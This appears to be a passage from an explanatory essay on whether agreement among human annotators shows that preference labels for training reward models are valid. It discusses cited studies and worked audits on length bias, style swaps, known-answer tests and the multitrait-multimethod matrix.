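Stiennon and colleagues also screened their labelers. They kept people who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough on practice examples, and later dismissed the weakest performers. They did this because labelers in an earlier project had favoured summaries that copied sentences from the source, and the resulting model wrote summaries that the researchers considered fairly poor. After the screening, labelers agreed with researchers on 77% of one set of pairs, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%).

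Whether screening labelers for agreement with the researchers made the labels more valid depends on what the labels were meant to measure. Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary as one that was good "according to our judgments", so matching the researchers was direct evidence of validity. It would be weaker evidence that Reddit's readers would find the summaries useful. If polished writing had swayed the researchers, the screening would have favoured labelers who were also swayed by it. According to *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025), OpenAI made agreement with its researchers one of four criteria for selecting labelers.

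### Narrower guidelines

Detailed instructions can raise agreement by changing the question. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups and gave each group the same 200 Twitter posts:

| Instructions | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
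| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines on hate speech | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The labels with a kappa of 0.78 are better for a social media company that wants to enforce a written policy. Disagreement then means that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines have a gap, and fixing either problem makes the labels more valid. But a researcher who wants to know what people find hateful needs the first group's answers. Röttger and colleagues argue that, for this purpose, an agreement statistic can at best measure how subjective the task is, not the quality of the data.

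Developers face the same choice when they write guidelines for preference labels. Annotators would probably agree more often if asked to choose "the response with fewer false statements" than "the better response", because the target is clearer. They might agree even more often if asked to choose the response with more citations, because citations are easy to count, but those labels would be a worse measure of accuracy. Kraus and Kroll recommend running a small pilot before changing the task, to find out whether the disagreements come from mistakes, unclear instructions or personal judgment.

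### Discussion

Discussion improves a label when someone points out evidence that another person missed. One post in Stiennon and colleagues' data came from a 20-year-old who was going on his first ever date. He explained that he had once had a girlfriend for three years, "but no actual dating happened". His own summary began "First date after 3 years in a relationship", while a model's summary said he was going on his first ever date.

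Suppose one researcher prefers the man's summary because it is shorter, and a colleague points out that readers might think he had just left a long relationship. If the first researcher had overlooked this and changes their mind, the label becomes a better measure of how faithful the summary is. If they still think brevity matters more but defer to a senior colleague, agreement rises just as much, but the label is no better. The 95% agreement after discussion could reflect both kinds of change, as could the rise in alpha from 0.41 to 0.71 among the SummEval experts, who saw one another's scores before revising their own. Developers who keep the original labels and record why people changed them can at least check which kind was more common.

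### Deleting contested pairs

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a standard process in which three annotators judge each pair and the developer discards pairs with less than 70% agreement. A two-to-one split is 67% agreement, so this rule keeps only unanimous pairs. It would delete 42% of Lv and colleagues' dataset of research reports and guarantee 100% agreement on the rest. A less drastic example is *Omni-Reward* (2025), a benchmark for reward models that judge text, images and other media. Its developers removed 15% of samples because annotators could not reach a consensus, and they report an alpha of 0.701. If they calculated alpha after removing those samples, the removal raised it.

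Deleting split votes works well if annotators make independent errors. In the earlier example, three annotators were each right about 70% of ordinary pairs, and in one version a misleading cue fooled all of them on a further 20% of pairs. Here is how often the majority label is right before and after a developer deletes the split votes:

| | All pairs | Unanimous pairs only |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 78% | 93% |
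| Shared cue on 20% of pairs | 63% | 55% |

Agreement rises to 100% in both cases. With the shared cue, however, the developer keeps every pair where the cue misled people and deletes only pairs where it did not. If the target is each person's own preference, deletion can also remove real differences in taste, which many of the contested pairs in HelpSteer2 seemed to reflect.

Stiennon and colleagues found that their attempts to filter the data "generally hurt reward model accuracy". Low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones, but including them was still better than leaving them out. Removing labelers who agreed less often with others did not help either. The majority choice of three labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single labeler, but the team usually collected one label per pair so that it could cover more pairs.

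Filtering can help when developers check the result against new judgments. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) used two reward models to choose which existing labels to keep and which to reverse. People who then judged the pairs agreed with 86% of the labels it kept and 92% of its reversals. With an older reward model as the filter, the figures were 69% and 57%. The developers needed the new human judgments to see that one filter was much better than the other.

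### Reward models trained on different levels of agreement

Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested the effect of selection more directly. From Stiennon and colleagues' data, they took pairs that more than one person had judged and built four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each. The sets contained the pairs with the highest agreement, the pairs with the lowest, a balanced mixture, and a random sample. In one low-agreement pair, 22 people split evenly between two summaries of a question about a road trip. In a high-agreement pair, all 22 chose the same summary.

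They trained one reward model on each set and compared its scores with the SummEval experts' ratings of news summaries. The table gives Kendall rank correlations, which run from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones:

| Training set | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Mixed agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
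| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

The mixed set did best on coherence and relevance, and the highest-agreement set did best on factual consistency. Gooding and Mansoor suggest that people agree most when one summary is clearly better, so a model trained only on such pairs may learn superficial signs of quality. The mixed set also produced the most accurate reward model on 1,267 new comparisons. A small summarizer trained with that reward model scored best on ROUGE, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference.

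The lowest-agreement set did worst on all four ratings. This is unsurprising, because a label from an 11-to-11 split does not show which summary people prefer. Gooding and Mansoor conclude that developers should still encourage good agreement but leave room for informed disagreement.

It is less clear that a deliberate mixture is better than a random sample. The random set has the highest average correlation across the four ratings (0.63, against 0.57 for both the highest-agreement and mixed sets). Gooding and Mansoor say that the random and mixed sets had similar distributions of agreement, yet the correlation with factual consistency was 0.69 for the random set and 0.35 for the mixed set. Only one model was trained on each set, so some of the differences in the table may be due to chance. The results are good evidence against training only on the most contested pairs, but they give developers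 little reason to train only on the least contested ones.

### Two further tests

A study of simulated movement had a more objective criterion. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, used people's preferences to train a simulated figure to stand, walk and run. Fifty people judged each pair of video clips, and a formula written for each task scored how well the figure then moved. A score of 1 means that training on people's preferences worked as well as training on the formula itself. After the first round of labels, the researchers trained on 100 pairs chosen in three ways:

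| Pairs used for training | Score for standing | Score for walking | Score for running |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 with the most agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| 100 chosen at random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| The 100 with the least agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

As in Gooding and Mansoor's study, the lowest-agreement pairs gave the worst results, and the highest-agreement pairs were not consistently better than randomly chosen ones. Because only 173 pairs were usable, the highest- and lowest-agreement sets shared 27 pairs, which probably narrowed the gap between their results.

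Agreement also rose during training, from a kappa of about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. Figures trained on human labels did better at first than those trained on labels calculated from the formula, but did worse after the last round, scoring 0.61 compared with 0.96 on the standing task. Metcalf and colleagues think people found it harder to guide the figure once its movements were close to the goal. The figure that people had trained to walk was running instead, with both feet off the ground at once. A developer who relied on kappa would have thought the labels were improving, though these results don't show that higher agreement made them worse.

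A more recent test used labels for how engaging a chatbot's replies were. In *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, three annotators judged each pair. The researchers trained reward models on different selections of the labels:

| Training labels | Accuracy on one random label per pair | Accuracy on unanimous pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None of these labels | 59.0% | 66.8% |
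| Unanimous pairs only | 59.0% | 70.9% |
| All labels, including conflicting ones | 58.9% | 70.6% |
| One random label per pair | 60.2% | 71.0% |

Training on unanimous pairs gave almost no advantage, although that set was smaller, so each of its labels may have been more useful. The choice of test set mattered much more. The model in the first row scored nearly 8 points higher on unanimous pairs with no further training. The researchers recommend testing on unanimous pairs because improvements are easier to detect there. This reasonably checks whether a model has learned what annotators have in common, but it leaves out the contested pairs, and the unanimous ones may include shared mistakes. The researchers also warn that tasks requiring factual precision may need stricter agreement than engagement does.

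### Is human agreement a ceiling for models?

Developers also use agreement to judge how much better a model could get. Lv and colleagues call their 71.4% pairwise agreement a "practical upper bound" for models trained on their labels. Their best model, which writes a scoring guide for each query, picked the preferred report 65.68% of the time. They conclude that the model has closed most of the gap to that bound and that its remaining errors come largely from ambiguous pairs.

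However, 71.4% is the lowest value that the ceiling could have. For each pair of reports, let d be the winning margin, meaning the share of all potential annotators who prefer the more popular report minus the share who prefer the other. An 80-to-20 split has a margin of 0.6. The best possible model always predicts the more popular report, so:

chance that two annotators agree = (1 + d²) / 2

chance that the model matches one annotator = (1 + d) / 2

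If agreement averages 0.714 across the dataset, the average of d² must be 2 × 0.714 − 1 = 0.428. The average of d can vary within limits:

- **Lower end.** Since d is between 0 and 1, d² is never larger than d. The average of d is therefore at least 0.428, and the best possible accuracy is at least (1 + 0.428)/2 = 71.4%. It is exactly 71.4% if annotators are unanimous on 42.8% of pairs and evenly split on the rest.
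- **Upper end.** The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares. The average of d is therefore at most √0.428 = 0.654, and the best possible accuracy is at most (1 + 0.654)/2 = 82.7%. This happens if every pair has the same 82.7-to-17.3 split.

A model can match an annotator more often than a second annotator does because it doesn't add a second person's variation. There is still a limit to how often it can match if it isn't told whose label it is predicting. A model that is given each person's earlier choices could exceed that limit if people have stable tastes.

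Lv and colleagues tested their model against the majority vote of three experts, which is easier to predict than a single vote if every pair leans the same amount:

| Pattern of disagreement | Two annotators agree | Best accuracy for one annotator's label | Best accuracy for a majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous on 42.8% of pairs, evenly split on the rest | 71.4% | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| 82.7-to-17.3 split on every pair | 71.4% | 82.7% | 92.1% |

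Their model could therefore be between 6 and 26 points below the best possible score. Three votes per pair can't narrow this range, because both patterns would produce three matching votes on 57.1% of pairs. The developers would need more votes on at least some pairs to find out how much of the remaining error comes from ambiguity.

In *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) used simulations to confirm that models can exceed human agreement. They trained a simple model on 1,000 labels from two simulated annotators who made noisy decisions. The annotators agreed with each other at an average kappa of only 0.16, but the model agreed with them at about 0.35. Models also exceeded agreement in many simulations where the two annotators had different standards. They fell short when they had too little of the information the annotators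 used. Richie and colleagues also cite 20 real systems that had exceeded agreement between annotators. Agreement and model performance tended to rise together in the simulations, which may explain why people mistake agreement for a limit on performance.

### Predicting labels and being right

Neither 71.4% nor 82.7% limits how often a model can be right about the target. If annotators are each right on 70% of pairs and make independent errors, any two of them agree 58% of the time. The best possible model is right about every pair, yet it matches a single annotator only 70% of the time.

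When annotators share an error, the most accurate model may look worse than a model that copies the error. Recall panel 1, whose raters mostly rewarded polish and agreed with one another on 80% of pairs:

| Model | Matches one of the panel's raters | Chooses the higher-quality response |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the panel's shared standard | 85% | 65% |
| Always judges quality correctly | 63% | 100% |

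A developer who treated 80% as the ceiling would conclude that the first model had nothing left to learn and that the second was poor.

*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) presents a proof that a model's accuracy against combined human labels can serve as a lower bound on its accuracy against the true answer. The proof has to rely on assumptions about people's errors, because a model that copied panel 1's majority vote perfectly would score 100% against the labels despite the error that the raters share.

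*UrbanAlign* (2026) treats human agreement as a ceiling on how well a model can predict people's impressions of city streets. Its developers estimated that agreement by repeatedly dividing voters into two groups and comparing each group's majority choice. The groups agreed 81.6% of the time on which of two photographs looked safer, and the model scored 81.8%, which the developers take to suggest that the category is "fully solved". This claim is too strong even for impressions, because agreement between two groups of voters is not a ceiling. A city that wanted to know which streets were actually safer would have to compare the model's choices with records of crime or accidents.

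## Tests that bear on validity directly

Crime and accident records could test people's judgments of street safety because they come from a different source than the judgments do. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) describes reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods that are as similar as possible, and validity as agreement between attempts that use methods as different as possible. Two annotators who read the same pair under the same instructions are using nearly identical methods.

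Each test below varies something that agreement studies hold constant. Several resemble the checks economists use on contingent valuation.

| Test | What it needs | What a failure shows | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known answers | Pairs for which a trusted source establishes the better response | The labels miss the target on pairs like these | Whether the labels are as accurate on pairs without a known answer |
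| Built-in quality differences | A way to make one response worse on purpose | Annotators missed the difference, or the method failed to create it | Whether annotators responded to quality or to a side effect, such as length |
| Same content, different style | Two versions of a response that differ only in presentation | Presentation alone changes people's choices | Whether annotators notice differences in substance |
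| Scope | Responses with a small flaw and a larger one | The labels do not reflect how serious a flaw is | Whether annotators give flaws the right weight |
| Different question formats | The same people judging the same responses in two ways | The format affects the answers, or the answers are unstable | Whether both formats share a bias |
| Later outcomes | Information on what happened to users | The labels do not predict what helps users | Whether the response caused the outcome |

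### Known answers

Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026), in *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment*, reported both agreement and accuracy. Their task was to decide whether records in two databases refer to the same thing. One record might describe the 2001 film *The Fast and the Furious* and another the whole film series, with the same name and director, in which case the records do not match. The two researchers independently scored 102 pairs. Their kappa was 0.902, and their combined scores were right 91.3% of the time.

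The annotators recognised all 50 matching pairs but misjudged nine of the 52 non-matching ones, an accuracy of 82.7% on the non-matches. Their individual scores differed by an average of only 0.38 points on a ten-point scale, so they probably made most of those errors together. If nine in ten pairs had been non-matches, the same error rates would have given an overall accuracy of about 84%. The annotators also designed the study, and hired annotators might do worse.

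Developers can do the same for preference labels by including programs they can test or questions with well-documented answers. These pairs should be about as hard as the rest of the dataset, and annotators should not be able to recognise them.

These tests also need enough pairs. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), people preferred the answer with the higher correctness score in 41 of 57 comparisons, excluding 39 ties. That is 72%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 59% to 82%, so people could be barely better than chance or fairly accurate. The correctness scores came from an AI judge, which the researchers were checking against people's choices. A mismatch could be a mistake by the judge or by the people, which is why a criterion has to be more trustworthy than the labels.

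### Quality differences made on purpose

Legal work rarely has an answer key. A good brief can lose because the facts are against the client, so the result of a case is weak evidence of the quality of the writing. *JudgmentBench* therefore created differences in quality deliberately. It had Claude Opus 4.6 write responses to 30 realistic legal tasks under instructions that covered six qualities, including depth of analysis, precision and completeness. The instructions set all six to "excellent", "good" or "intermediate", and the model wrote 50 versions for each task and level.

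A lawyer with more than 30 years of experience judged the differences realistic. GPT-5.4 preferred the excellent response to the good one in 69 of 100 comparisons, and the good one to the intermediate one in 67. Other methods produced clearer differences, but the researchers wanted the comparisons to be hard.

They then recruited 51 lawyers. For each task, a lawyer either compared the three responses in pairs or scored each one on a rubric, an expert-written list of points to award or deduct.

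| | Preferences | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Individual comparisons that favoured the higher intended quality | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Average rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling judgments on each task | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per evaluation | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

Pooling explains how fairly inaccurate individual judgments produced a nearly perfect ranking. Each pair of quality levels received about 17 preference judgments per task. If each judgment is right 66.9% of the time and errors are independent, the majority is right about 93% of the time. Yet two lawyers favoured the same quality level only 55.3% of the time, a lower rate than in any of the agreement studies listed earlier. The lawyers usually saw different versions of the responses, which may have lowered that figure.

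The response with the higher intended quality was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons, so a lawyer who always chose the longer response would have scored 99.3%. The lawyers' scores are therefore not strong evidence that the preferences were valid.

To find out how much length mattered, the researchers brought back 12 of the lawyers for 300 comparisons they had already judged. The excellent response stayed the same, but the model rewrote the weaker one to be longer. If the excellent response had 1,400 words and the weaker one 1,000, the new version would have about 1,800. The share of choices favouring the excellent response fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

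The researchers divided the original advantage into a part that goes with length, L, and a remainder, Q. If reversing the lengths reverses L and leaves Q unchanged:

before: 50 + Q + L = 70.3

after: 50 + Q − L = 43.7

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives L = 13.3 percentage points, which leaves Q = 7.0. Length is therefore associated with 13.3 of the original 20.3 points above chance, or about 66%, with a wide confidence interval of about 44% to 94%.

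The researchers caution that this 66% is not necessarily bias. Good legal work often needs more words to cover unusual cases and fine distinctions, so the longer rewrites may have contained more useful analysis. Rewriting could also have changed quality in other ways.

The results by experience are hard to interpret for the same reason. Lawyers with 20 or more years of practice favoured the response intended to be better in only 55.7% of comparisons, while those with four to seven years did so in 74.3%. The senior lawyers were worse judges if the instructions mainly changed quality, but they may have been less influenced by length if that was the main change. The rubrics' poor result is also ambiguous, because they may have missed real differences or rewarded things that the instructions did not change.

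Creating the worse response in a pair by adding errors to a good one gives more control over how the two differ, but the edits can leave recognisable traces. *DT2IT-MRM* (2026) warns that reward models trained on such pairs learn the pattern of the edits and do poorly on other data.

### The same content in a different style

The reverse design changes only the presentation, so valid labels of substance should favour neither version. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) made pairs of this kind for length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. A language model rewrote a response to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites with each other so that the effects of rewriting would not be mistaken for the effects of the feature. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the majority choice counted.

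On average, people slightly disfavoured the exaggerated features (a correlation of −0.12), while a strong reward model favoured them (0.36). People chose the flattering version about half the time, while AI judges chose it 75% to 85% of the time. This suggests that people have no general preference for flattery, although an even split could also mean that some liked it and others disliked it. People did largely share the reward models' preference for lists. In a sample of those models' training data, when only one response contained a list, annotators had chosen that response 65.5% of the time.

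Changing style without changing content is hard. In one of the printed examples, the short version says that exercise improves heart health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long version also mentions jogging or cycling for at least 30 minutes a day. An annotator who chose the long version for that advice would seem to be biased towards length. Developers should therefore have someone check that both versions make the same claims.

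### Larger flaws should cost more

A scope test for preference labels works best if the larger flaw contains the smaller one. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot to summarise a lease. One summary leaves out a rule about bicycles in the hallway, and another leaves out both that rule and the notice period. The second summary is no better than the first, however much annotators care about bicycles. When annotators compare each with a complete summary, they should prefer the complete one more often in the second comparison. If they prefer it 65% of the time in both, the labels do not reflect the missing notice period. With 100 judgments of each comparison, a rise from 65% to 80% would probably be real, while a rise to 70% could easily be chance.

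The harm-rating check by Ghafouri and colleagues was similar, but nested flaws leave less doubt about which response is worse.

The lawyers' choices seemed to pass a scope test only until the response lengths were reversed. In the 300 repeated comparisons, they first preferred the excellent response to the good one 64.2% of the time and to the intermediate one 74.4% of the time. After the reversal, they did so 45.0% and 42.8% of the time, so a larger difference in intended quality no longer led them to choose the excellent response more often. The rewritten intermediate responses also had a larger length advantage than the rewritten good ones, which could have hidden some sensitivity to quality. Either way, developers should keep response lengths similar in a scope test.

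### Asking the same question in another format

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, compared ratings of individual responses with pairwise choices on 720 items from Anthropic's preference data, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. Two graduate students judged each item in both formats. They rated each response from 1 to 5, and at another time chose between the two responses or said they had no preference. To compare the formats, the researchers treated the higher-rated response as the preferred one.

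| Comparison | Same preference | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Two students, single ratings | 54% | 0.38 |
| Two students, pairwise choices | 59% | 0.40 |
| One student's ratings and choices | 60% | 0.50 |

Agreement was similar in the two formats, so it gave no reason to prefer either. But students' own preferences matched across formats only 60% of the time. Disagreement also fell on different items in each format, with only about 25% overlap between the most disputed ones. A developer who deleted contested items would therefore delete mostly different ones depending on which format they used.

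Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the formats may measure different things. That is possible, but they did not repeat either format, so they could not tell how often students would have changed their answers anyway. Students' scores in the two formats correlated at 0.55. If each format had a test-retest reliability of 0.60, correcting for noise would raise this to 0.92, and the formats would be measuring nearly the same thing. With a reliability of 0.90, the corrected figure would be only 0.61. Repeating some items in each format would help settle the question.

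Changing the format of responses can also reveal that ratings depend on a cue such as length. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), people who heard responses were about as consistent with one another as people who read them, but length affected the listeners' ratings less. Developers of voice assistants should therefore be careful about using labels collected from text.

Some changes in format hardly matter for preference labels. *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (2026) reports that a seven-level scale lowered one AI judge's humour ratings by 7.6 percentage points, but its rankings stayed almost the same across formats.

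### What happens to users afterwards

Some responses are meant to have an effect that a developer can measure. For the student with the statistics problem, the developer could check whether they can solve a similar one a week later. A study could randomly give students either the response that annotators preferred or the one they rejected, and compare the results. The assignment needs to be random because students who choose detailed explanations may already be more motivated. The study would need about 1,500 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 65% in the share who succeed.

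People's preferences can be poor predictors of results. In *Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), people worked with AI partners and chose which they preferred. Objective measures, such as performance, predicted their choices 62% of the time, while their own ratings of the partners predicted them 81% to 84% of the time. People evidently cared about things that the objective measures missed. A developer who wants better results should therefore not rely on users' choices alone, though these might be enough for one who wants users to enjoy working with the system.

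Developers can also ask people to judge a response after seeing its consequences. *RLHS* (2025) trained a model on hindsight judgments made after seeing simulated consequences. In a study with people, this model served users' interests better than one trained on ordinary feedback, and users rated it higher in hindsight. A hindsight judgment is closer to a considered preference than a first impression is, though users may still not know what would have happened with the other response.

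### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Campbell and Fiske also wanted to know whether a measure could tell one trait from another. They proposed measuring at least two traits by at least two methods and putting all the correlations in one table. In an early example, students' ratings of their classmates' courtesy had a reliability of 0.82 but correlated at only 0.13 with courtesy as measured by a word-association test. The same ratings correlated at 0.74 with ratings of honesty. The association test was very noisy, with a reliability of 0.28, but the noise in both measures would still have allowed a correlation of up to 0.48.

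In this invented example, annotators rate 200 chatbot answers to medical questions for accuracy and clarity. Separately, a pharmacist checks the answers for errors, and a quiz tests how well readers understood them. Higher scores are better on every measure, and the figures in brackets are reliabilities.

| | Accuracy rating | Clarity rating | Pharmacist's check | Reader quiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
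| Accuracy rating | (0.80) | | | |
| Clarity rating | 0.70 | (0.82) | | |
| Pharmacist's check | 0.25 | 0.22 | (0.90) | |
| Reader quiz | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.15 | (0.85) |

The correlations between two measures of the same trait are 0.25 for accuracy and 0.45 for clarity. Campbell and Fiske set four conditions:

- **Measures of the same trait should correlate.** Both figures are clearly above zero.
- **They should correlate more than measures with neither trait nor method in common.** Those correlations are 0.22 and 0.24. Clarity passes easily, but accuracy passes by a margin that could be chance.
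- **They should also correlate more than different traits measured by the same method.** Both fail, because the two ratings correlate at 0.70.
- **The traits should be related in the same pattern whichever methods are used.** Testing this requires at least three traits.

The annotators' clarity ratings provide some information about clarity, but their accuracy ratings provide little information specific to accuracy. The annotators probably based both ratings largely on their overall impression, which is called a halo effect.

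Real datasets often measure several traits with only one method. In *HelpSteer2*, ratings of helpfulness and correctness had a correlation of 0.943. Correct answers may be more helpful, or annotators may have barely distinguished the two. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, notes that high correlations between traits are not on their own evidence of a halo effect, because good writers tend to do well on several traits. Separating these explanations requires a second method.

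*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023) suggests using different raters as the methods when people judge generated text. This is convenient, but raters with the same instructions may share the same halo effect. Meeting only the first condition is weak evidence of validity. In *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026), 99% of 360 tests on simulated users met the first condition, but only 68% met all of the first three.

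### An audit of 1,000 pairs

Suppose a developer can afford three labels on each of 1,000 pairs, at 50 cents a label, and wants to know which answers to practical questions are more accurate. Ten annotators do the work. The developer could divide the 1,000 places like this:

| Use | Pairs | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 750 | 2,250 |
| Repeats of ordinary pairs, shown to the same annotators a week later | 50 | 150 |
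| Known answers, with the correct response longer and better formatted | 100 | 300 |
| Style swaps: the same 100 pairs, with the wrong response longer and better formatted | 100 | 300 |

No annotator sees both versions of a pair. A specialist checks that each swap has left the mistake in place and added no new ones. The repeats test each annotator's consistency about 15 times, which is too few to rank individuals.

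Before collecting any labels, the developer decides which test results would change how they use the data. No accepted standard exists for these cutoffs, so they should depend on how much harm a wrong label would do.

| Result | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 70% of repeated answers match | Adds a tie option or rewrites the question, then collects new labels |
| The majority is right on fewer than 70 of the 100 known answers | Does not use the labels to measure accuracy |
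| The style swap lowers that number by more than 15 | Uses only pairs with similar presentation and relabels the rest in a common format |
| None of these | Trains on the labels and publishes the audit beside the agreement rate |

Suppose that annotators agree with one another on 76% of ordinary pairs and give the same answer 86% of the time when they repeat a pair. The majority is right on 84 of the 100 pairs with known answers, but on only 52 after the swap. By the method used for the lawyers' choices, presentation accounts for (84 − 52)/2 = 16 percentage points and substance for (84 + 52)/2 − 50 = 18. The drop from 84 to 52 is too large to be plausibly due to chance.

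Without the swaps, the developer would have seen good agreement, good consistency and 84% accuracy, and would probably have trained on everything. If 300 of the 750 ordinary pairs differ clearly in length or formatting, the developer instead relabels those and trains on the other 450. If the purpose had been to learn which answers people like at first sight, the same result would not have ruled out any pairs.

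### Cost and taste

The audit uses 750 labels, or $375 of a $1,500 budget. Preparing the known answers could cost more, because a specialist who needs 15 minutes for each of the 100 pairs, including the swapped version, would work for 25 hours. It is therefore reasonable to object that an audit costs too much for one small dataset. But the precision of the result depends on the number of test pairs, not the size of the dataset, so the same 100 pairs could check 100,000 labels of the same kind. The developer could also reuse the pairs with new annotators, as long as the pairs stay secret.

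Expert labels are expensive to collect and to audit. *JudgmentBench* valued its lawyers' 242 hours at about $48,500. But the 300 comparisons with reversed lengths, which changed the interpretation of the whole study, would take less than ten hours at the original median pace. Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that small checks can be useful, though they say the minimum needed to improve the data is still unknown.

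Validity is harder to test when labels record taste. There is no answer key for which of two poems a person likes, so a known-answers test would be a mistake. A preference for lists is not an error either if people want lists. But a developer can still check a claim about someone's taste against that person's later behavior, such as what they choose next time or keep using.

People's earlier ratings can be weak predictors of their later preferences. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) estimated how much weight people gave to features such as length and relevance when they first rated chatbot responses. These weights correctly predicted which of two later responses a person would prefer in 54.8% of 17,908 pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Both responses in each pair came from the same model, so they may have been hard to tell apart, and the chosen features may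 have missed what people liked. The result gives developers little reason to tailor responses using those weights, but it does not show that people had no stable tastes.

Developers can also ask people whether they endorse the reasons for their choices. Someone who often picks the longer answer could see a long and a short version with the same content and say whether they want the extra length. If they do, length is part of their taste, but if they prefer the short version, their earlier labels were a poor guide to what they want.
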